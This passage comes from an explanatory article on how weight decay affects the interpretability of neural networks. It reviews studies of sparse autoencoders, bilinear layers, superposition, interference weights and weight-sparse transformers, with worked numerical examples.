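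Decay can also change the relative sizes of weights within a single unit. Suppose one input to a scale-invariant unit is always zero, so its weight never receives a gradient. If all the unit's weights start at 0.02, this weight shrinks to 0.00013 after 50,000 steps in the example above, while the others settle around 0.071, leaving it at 0.2% of their size. Without decay, it stays at 0.02 while the others grow to 0.224, leaving it at 9% of their size. Decay therefore makes the unit sparser relative to its own scale.

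The effect of weight decay on a matrix's rank depends on whether something else restores the size that the matrix loses. If normalisation or a gain restores it completely, the loss gradient does not have to, and the singular values keep their proportions. Otherwise, the gradient has to rebuild each direction separately, and the directions that matter least to the loss can disappear. The low-rank attention layers that Kobayashi and colleagues observed are consistent with this, since the size of the query-key product affects the attention scores. Decay may also reduce rank indirectly by raising the effective learning rate, which makes training noisier. Ziyin found that noise can push products of matrices towards low rank.

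### Reading the weights

The raw size of a weight is therefore a poor guide to its importance when a later normalisation or gain can change its effect. Comparing weight sizes across layers can be especially misleading. In a small network described in *Weight-norm Criticality* (2026), decay shrank two scale-invariant layers much more than the output layer, although all three had the same learning rate and decay strength.

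A reader can easily remove some of these distortions by rescaling the weights. If a gain multiplies an input before it reaches a matrix, the reader can multiply the matching column of the matrix by that gain. For example, weights of 0.1 and 0.3 with gains of 6 and 1 act as 0.6 and 0.3, so the smaller weight has the larger effect when the normalised inputs are equally large. If normalisation cancels the overall size of a matrix, the reader can divide the matrix by its norm to compare it with other versions of the same layer, such as those trained with a different decay strength.

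Neither correction removes the noise that keeps useless weights away from zero. Researchers still have to change a weight and measure the effect on the output to find out whether it matters.

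## Does weight decay make realistic networks easier to interpret?

Weight decay makes some image and language models easier to analyse, but no experiment has shown that it makes their individual weights readable. The studies that vary only weight decay measure the activity of a network's units, the number of directions its matrices use, or how easily it learns new tasks. Researchers have had more success making weights readable by forcing most of them to zero during training.

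### Sparse autoencoders on vision transformers

A unit in a large network often responds to several unrelated things, so researchers rarely interpret units one at a time. Many use a sparse autoencoder instead, a second network that learns to rewrite the activity of one layer as a sum of a few features from a long list. In a common version, which *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision* (2025) describes for image models, the autoencoder converts the layer's activity **h** into feature strengths **z** and then back into an approximation **ĥ**:

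**z** = ReLU(Wₑ(**h** − **b**))

**ĥ** = W_d**z** + **c**

Training minimises ‖**h** − **ĥ**‖² + α‖**z**‖₁. The first term penalises reconstruction error, and the second is an L1 penalty that keeps most feature strengths at zero. The list contains many more features than the layer has units, so each feature can specialise. To interpret a feature, people usually look at the inputs that activate it most.

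*Weight Decay Shapes Representation Geometry* (2026) examines whether the way a network was trained affects how well autoencoders work on it. The study covers 64 small vision transformers, trained with varying settings on images of traffic signs. Weight decay affected the autoencoders' behaviour more than any other setting.

The study uses several measures. Monosemanticity is the degree to which a feature responds to a single concept. A dead feature is one that never switches on. Cross-entropy recovery measures how well the network still performs when the reconstruction replaces the layer's real activity. For example, if the loss is 0.5 with the real activity, 2.5 with the activity set to zero and 0.9 with the reconstruction, the reconstruction avoids 1.6 of the 2.0 increase in loss, so the recovery is 80%.

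In the deep layers, recovery was better when monosemanticity was higher and when there were fewer dead features. The networks differed in several settings at once, so these correlations do not show that weight decay improved any of the three measures.

A second set of runs, which varied only the decay, showed a sharp threshold near λ = 0.01. The autoencoders kept reusing the same small set of features below the threshold but used a diverse range above it. This is direct evidence that decay can change what an interpretability tool finds in a transformer. The threshold may differ in other settings, because Verma's experiments on modular addition showed that such boundaries depend on the type of network and probably on the length of training. The reason for the effect is also unknown. In layers followed by normalisation, for example, decay may act by changing the effective learning rate.

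Better autoencoder results do not necessarily mean a better understanding of the network. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that an autoencoder can reconstruct activity well while recovering few of the true features. For image models, *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision* reports that the images that activate a feature most can be misleading if the feature does not correspond to one place in the image. Autoencoders also describe a layer's activity, not the weights that produce it.

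A separate technique penalises the weights of the autoencoder itself. In *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, Jedryszek and Crook (2026) added L1 or L2 penalties to the encoder and decoder. On handwritten digits, the L2 penalty produced a core of features that closely matched between runs with different random seeds. On a language model's activity, it increased the number of features shared between runs and made it easier to steer the model by changing them, but it didn't change interpretability scores.

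### Fewer patterns, but not sparser ones

Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-Based Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested the effect of decay on weights more directly. They studied bilinear layers, which multiply two weighted sums of the inputs instead of applying a function such as ReLU:

g(**x**) = (W**x**) ⊙ (V**x**)

The symbol ⊙ means that matching entries are multiplied. Because the layer contains only products of inputs, linear algebra can rewrite its output exactly. For any chosen output, such as the score for the digit 5, the result is a sum of terms of the form

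e(**v** · **x**)²

Each eigenvector **v** is a pattern that the layer compares with the input, and its eigenvalue e is the strength and sign of that pattern's effect.

For example, suppose a unit computes (x₁ + x₂)(x₁ − x₂). All four of its weights have size 1, and both factors mix the two inputs. But the product is x₁² − x₂², so the eigenvectors are (1, 0), with eigenvalue 1, and (0, 1), with eigenvalue −1. The unit compares the sizes of its two inputs, which is much clearer from the eigenvectors than from the weights.

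Pearce, Dooms and colleagues trained such networks to recognise handwritten digits. Each digit had 512 eigenvalues, but only a small fraction of them mattered. For the digit 5, the two strongest positive patterns detected the horizontal stroke at the top, in slightly different positions. Keeping only a few patterns per digit lowered accuracy by about 0.01%.

They then varied weight decay and the amount of random noise added to the training images. To count the important entries in a list of numbers, they used (L1 norm/L2 norm)². This is 4 for (1, 1, 1, 1), 1 for (1, 0, 0, 0) and about 1.6 for (1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1). Applied to the eigenvalues, it counts the patterns that matter, and applied to a pattern, it counts the pixels that matter. Their appendix gives these results:

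| Change in training | Number of important patterns | Number of important pixels per pattern |
|---|---|---|
| More weight decay | Falls | Hardly changes |
| More input noise | Rises | Falls |

The main text instead says that noise lowers the number of important patterns, although it cites the same appendix. Both passages say that noise makes the patterns look more like digits.

Decay therefore reduces the number of patterns, while noise makes each pattern cleaner. Pearce, Dooms and colleagues call this reduction extremely useful because analysing a model completely then takes much less work. Networks trained without regularisation also had patterns that focused on stray pixels, a sign of overfitting, but decay had little effect on the patterns themselves. This fits the theory, in which decay on products of weights can remove whole directions but does not favour directions that use few inputs.

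They also found simple structure in language models with bilinear layers. In one model, they traced how a word such as "not" reverses the sentiment of the word predicted next. In models with up to 335 million weights, two eigenvectors were enough to approximate most of the autoencoder features they examined, with a correlation above 0.75 when the feature was active. These models were all trained with λ = 0.1, so the language results do not show whether decay contributed to this structure.

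### Decay during language model pretraining

Han and colleagues varied weight decay in language models with 0.5 to 4 billion parameters. Their finding most relevant to interpretability came from linear probes, which are simple classifiers that predict a property of the text from a weighted sum of a layer's activities. One set of probes was used to classify film reviews as positive or negative, and another to sort news articles into four topics.

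The probes tended to be more accurate for models trained with stronger decay. This was true at every layer and in all five groups of models, although accuracy did not rise with every increase in decay. Decay was the only setting that changed within each group, so the experiment isolates its effect.

A more accurate probe means that information is easier to extract with a weighted sum. This helps researchers who want to monitor a model's activity, but it doesn't mean that the model's own weights are easier to read. The probe can combine thousands of units that each contribute a little and also respond to other things. The model also might not use the information that the probe finds.

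The other measurements are less relevant. Strong decay lowered the rank of the query-key products, which leaves fewer directions to explain. But halving the rank of a 128-dimensional attention head would still leave 64 directions, and Han and colleagues did not test whether the remaining directions had a clear meaning. Decay also narrowed the gap between training and validation loss in one group of models, which suggests less overfitting. The better results after fine-tuning measure performance rather than interpretability.

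These results show that stronger decay need not make a language model much worse, so researchers could test whether it makes such models easier to interpret. For models trained on 20 tokens per parameter, validation loss was lowest at values of λ between 0.5 and 1.0, well above the usual 0.1. For a model trained on 140 tokens per parameter, raising λ from 0.1 to 0.3 increased validation loss only from 2.609 to 2.621, and the model performed better after fine-tuning. With λ = 1.0, the loss was 2.706.

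### Superposition

One reason why weights are hard to read is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has units. Suppose that two units have to store three features, A, B and C. The network can represent them as three arrows of length 1 in a plane, 120 degrees apart:

| Feature | Unit 1 | Unit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 |
| B | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| C | −0.5 | −0.87 |

To read a feature back, the network compares the units' activity with that feature's arrow and applies a ReLU. If only A is active, the comparisons give 1 for A and −0.5 for B and C. The ReLU sets the negative numbers to zero, so the result is exact. If A and B are active together, each comes back at half strength. Superposition therefore works well for features that rarely occur together, but neither unit has a single meaning.

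Weight decay works against superposition because each stored feature adds to the weight norm. The squared weights in the table add up to 3. If the network stored only A and B, one in each unit, they would add up to 2. A feature that rarely occurs may not reduce the loss enough to offset the added penalty.

In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) used weight decay to control superposition in a small model of this kind. The model is trained to compress a list of features into fewer dimensions and then recover the list. Each active feature has a random strength between 0 and 2.

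A simplified calculation shows why decay removes rare features first. Suppose that a feature is active in a share p of the examples, that no other feature interferes with it and that biases play no role. If the squared length of its arrow is s, the network recovers s times the true strength, so the average squared error is (4/3)p(1 − s)². With an L2 penalty of (λ/2)s, the total is lowest at

s = 1 − 3λ/(16p)

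or at zero if this number is negative. For λ = 0.1, the formula gives:

| Share of examples with the feature, p | Squared length of its arrow, s |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.96 |
| 0.05 | 0.63 |
| 0.01 | 0 |

The arrow can shrink to exactly zero because the network uses the same weights to store the feature and to read it back, so the output depends on a product of decayed weights. Liu, Liu and Gore used a modified AdamW, so the exact threshold does not apply to their runs.

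They trained models with 1,000 features and 10 to 100 dimensions, and varied weight decay from −1 to 1. With strong positive decay, the models stored roughly as many features as they had dimensions, mostly the common ones. With negative decay, they stored nearly all the features as overlapping vectors. The change between these extremes was smooth and occurred whether the features had similar or very different frequencies.

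However, negative decay in these experiments differs from having no decay, because it pulls every arrow towards length 1 and so actively keeps rare features in the model. The main comparison was between decay values of −1 and 0.1, so the contrast is larger than it would be between ordinary training with and without decay.

At a given number of dimensions, the models with less superposition had a higher loss, because ignoring a rare feature is worse than storing it imperfectly. A model with strong decay may therefore be easier to interpret partly because it has learned less.

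Superposition is common in real language models. Liu, Liu and Gore examined the output matrices of models from four families, ranging from about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. Each matrix has one row per token (a word or part of a word) and many more rows than dimensions. The rows overlapped as the theory of strong superposition predicts, with an average squared overlap of roughly one divided by the number of dimensions. For a model with 1,024 dimensions, the typical overlap is about 0.03.

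None of these models needed negative decay to reach this state. Liu, Liu and Gore suggest that cross-entropy may encourage it, since pushing down the score of even an unimportant token lowers the loss. They expect ordinary decay to suppress superposition and propose encouraging superposition to improve performance, but they did not test this by training language models with different amounts of decay. Decay at the usual strength may reduce superposition somewhat but is unlikely to eliminate it.

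### Large weights that serve no purpose

Superposition also affects the weights between features. In the example with three features, the overlaps between the arrows act as connections. Each feature has a necessary connection of 1 to itself and an unnecessary connection of −0.5 to each of the others. *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025), an informal note by researchers at Anthropic, calls such unnecessary connections interference weights. They arise because several features have to share the same units.

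Interference weights can be too large to ignore. Olah and colleagues built a model with 128 features in 16 dimensions in which the sizes of useful and interference weights overlapped, so no cutoff could separate them. They chose its settings to reproduce patterns seen in an earlier language model, so the model shows that the problem can arise but not how common it is.

In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) found the same problem in a trained one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters. They used a tool similar to a sparse autoencoder to find features in the middle layer, then multiplied the weight matrices to get about 331 million *virtual weights*, which are the direct connections between tokens, positions, features and outputs.

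One of these weights connects the token "IN" to the output "utions". It is the largest direct connection from "IN" to any output, but "utions" never follows "IN" in the training data. Whenever this weight affects a prediction, it makes the prediction worse. It does little damage because other parts of the network usually outweigh it.

Turner and colleagues measured how much each virtual weight changes the model's predictions, which they call its effectiveness. For a sample of weights, they also measured whether removing the weight raises or lowers the loss. Among the connections from "IN" to the outputs, the median weight was about a third as large as the largest, but its effectiveness was 10,000 times smaller than the maximum. Size was therefore a poor guide to importance for these connections, but it was a good guide in other cases, such as a feature for Chinese text whose largest weights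 pointed to parts of Chinese characters.

Removing the least effective 70% of the virtual weights raised the loss by about 0.01, and removing 85% raised it by 0.07. Pruning by size raised the loss much more. But tens of millions of virtual weights remained, and almost half of the weights sampled were at least slightly helpful on average, so removing interference alone did not make even this tiny model simple.

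The model was trained for only one pass through the data and without weight decay, though training used another method to control the size of the weights. Its large harmful weights therefore do not show that weight decay fails to remove interference.

In theory, decay cannot remove an interference weight separately from the useful connections, because virtual weights are products of shared parameters. In the example with three features, shrinking every entry in the table by 10% shrinks both the useful connections and the interference by 19%, from 1 to 0.81 and from −0.5 to −0.405. Training may then restore the useful connections, but this restores the interference too, unless the arrows move or the network drops a feature. The argument that decay shrinks useless weights to zero therefore doesn't apply to virtual weights, because the network can't change them separately.

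### Forcing most weights to zero

Researchers can directly limit the number of nonzero weights instead of relying on weight decay to leave few important ones. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) did this at OpenAI with language models trained on Python code, in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. After each AdamW step, they kept only the largest entries in every weight matrix and set the rest to zero. They started with dense matrices and gradually reduced the number of entries they kept. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

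L2 decay favours many small weights over one large weight with the same effect, whereas a limit on the number of nonzero weights favours the single large one. The limit also discourages superposition, because a feature spread over many units needs many connections.

To measure interpretability, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks, such as closing a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that could still do it when they fixed every unit outside the circuit at its average activity. They measured a circuit's size by counting its nonzero weights. Circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model with the same pretraining loss. Removing only a circuit's units severely damaged performance, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

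The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One unit detects any opening quotation mark, and another distinguishes single from double marks. An attention head later uses the first unit to find the opening mark and copies the value of the second to predict the closing mark. The circuit's main components have only 41 connections in total, including the 9 in the circuit, so a person might have found it without knowing the task.

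Another circuit counts how deeply lists are nested by averaging a signal for opening brackets over the preceding text. Gao and colleagues therefore predicted that a very long list would dilute the average and make the model close too few brackets. The full model made this mistake, and so did dense models of similar ability. This is strong evidence for their explanation, because the explanation predicted behaviour they had not used to find the circuit.

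However, sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, both in training and in use. For a model of fixed total size, greater sparsity makes the circuits smaller but raises the pretraining loss. Making the model larger while keeping the number of nonzero weights constant shrinks the circuits and lowers the loss, but Gao and colleagues struggled to go beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights without losing interpretability. They think such models are unlikely ever to match the most capable dense ones.

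According to Turner and colleagues, a replication by Drori found that circuits in weight-sparse models can be small and interpretable but unfaithful to what the model computes. Gao and colleagues note that fixing units at their average activity is an imperfect test of faithfulness. They also allowed only about a quarter of the activities in the network to be nonzero during training, so sparse weights may not account for all of the improvement.

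### Describing weights one at a time

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, tested whether a short description can predict when a single weight matters. They set the weight to zero and recorded where in a large body of text the model's predictions changed most. They then gave these passages to a language model, which proposed up to 100 simple rules, written as short computer programs, such as "the current token is *import* or *from*".

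A good rule must identify the places where the weight is needed and exclude the others. Suppose that removing a weight raises the loss by 0.0010. If restoring it only where the rule holds reduces the increase to 0.0001, the rule recovers 90% of the effect. If restoring it only where the rule does not hold reduces the increase to 0.0009, those places recover 10%. The score is the lower of the first percentage and 100% minus the second, which are both 90% here. A rule needed a score of at least 75% and could apply to no more than half of the text.

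Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim tested four models: one of Gao and colleagues' sparse models, a sparse and a dense model that Drori had trained on short stories, and Pythia-70m, a dense model trained on general text. The table gives the share of nonzero weights with a successful rule. The last column is the strictest test, in which the rule had to work reliably across ten new samples of text:

| Model | Same text | New text | Ten new samples |
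|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, sparse | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori, sparse | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori, dense | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, dense | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The abstract gives a range of 12% to 31% for sparse models, which does not match any of the columns. The comparison between Drori's two models is the most informative, because they have the same architecture and training text. The share of nonzero weights that could be reliably described was about six times as large in the sparse model. Changing the language model that wrote the rules shifted the rates by up to about 30 percentage points, but the order of the four models stayed the same.

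In the sparse models, the weights with the largest effect on the loss were also the easiest to describe. About a quarter of them had reliable rules. One unit in Gao and colleagues' model responded mainly to numbers, and the rules for its nine nonzero input weights described separate weights for numbers of one, two and three digits.

Even so, in both sparse models, at least 85% of the nonzero weights had no reliable description. Some of these weights may have a clear role that the rules could not express, because most rules used only one or two neighbouring tokens and could not refer to meaning. A successful rule is also only a partial explanation, since it predicts when a weight matters but not what the weight does.

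### What researchers have not tried on large models

The sparse and dense models differ in how many weights they may use, so comparing them does not reveal the effect of decay. Decay could influence which weights remain in a sparse model, because the method keeps the largest ones. But Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim used models that others had trained and did not compare different decay strengths. Their low rate for Pythia-70m is also weak evidence about decay, because there was no matching model trained with more or less decay.

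Among the studies above, Han and colleagues compared the largest models that differed only in weight decay, which were language models with up to 4 billion parameters. They measured probe accuracy and matrix rank but did not look for circuits, train sparse autoencoders or try to describe individual weights. The study that combined a decay sweep with autoencoders used small image models.

Results from these models may not carry over to the largest language models, which often train on far more text for their size. In Han and colleagues' experiments, the decay strength that gave the best results after fine-tuning fell from 1.0 to 0.3 when training text rose from 20 to 140 tokens per parameter. Developers of heavily trained models may therefore be less able to increase decay for interpretability without hurting performance.
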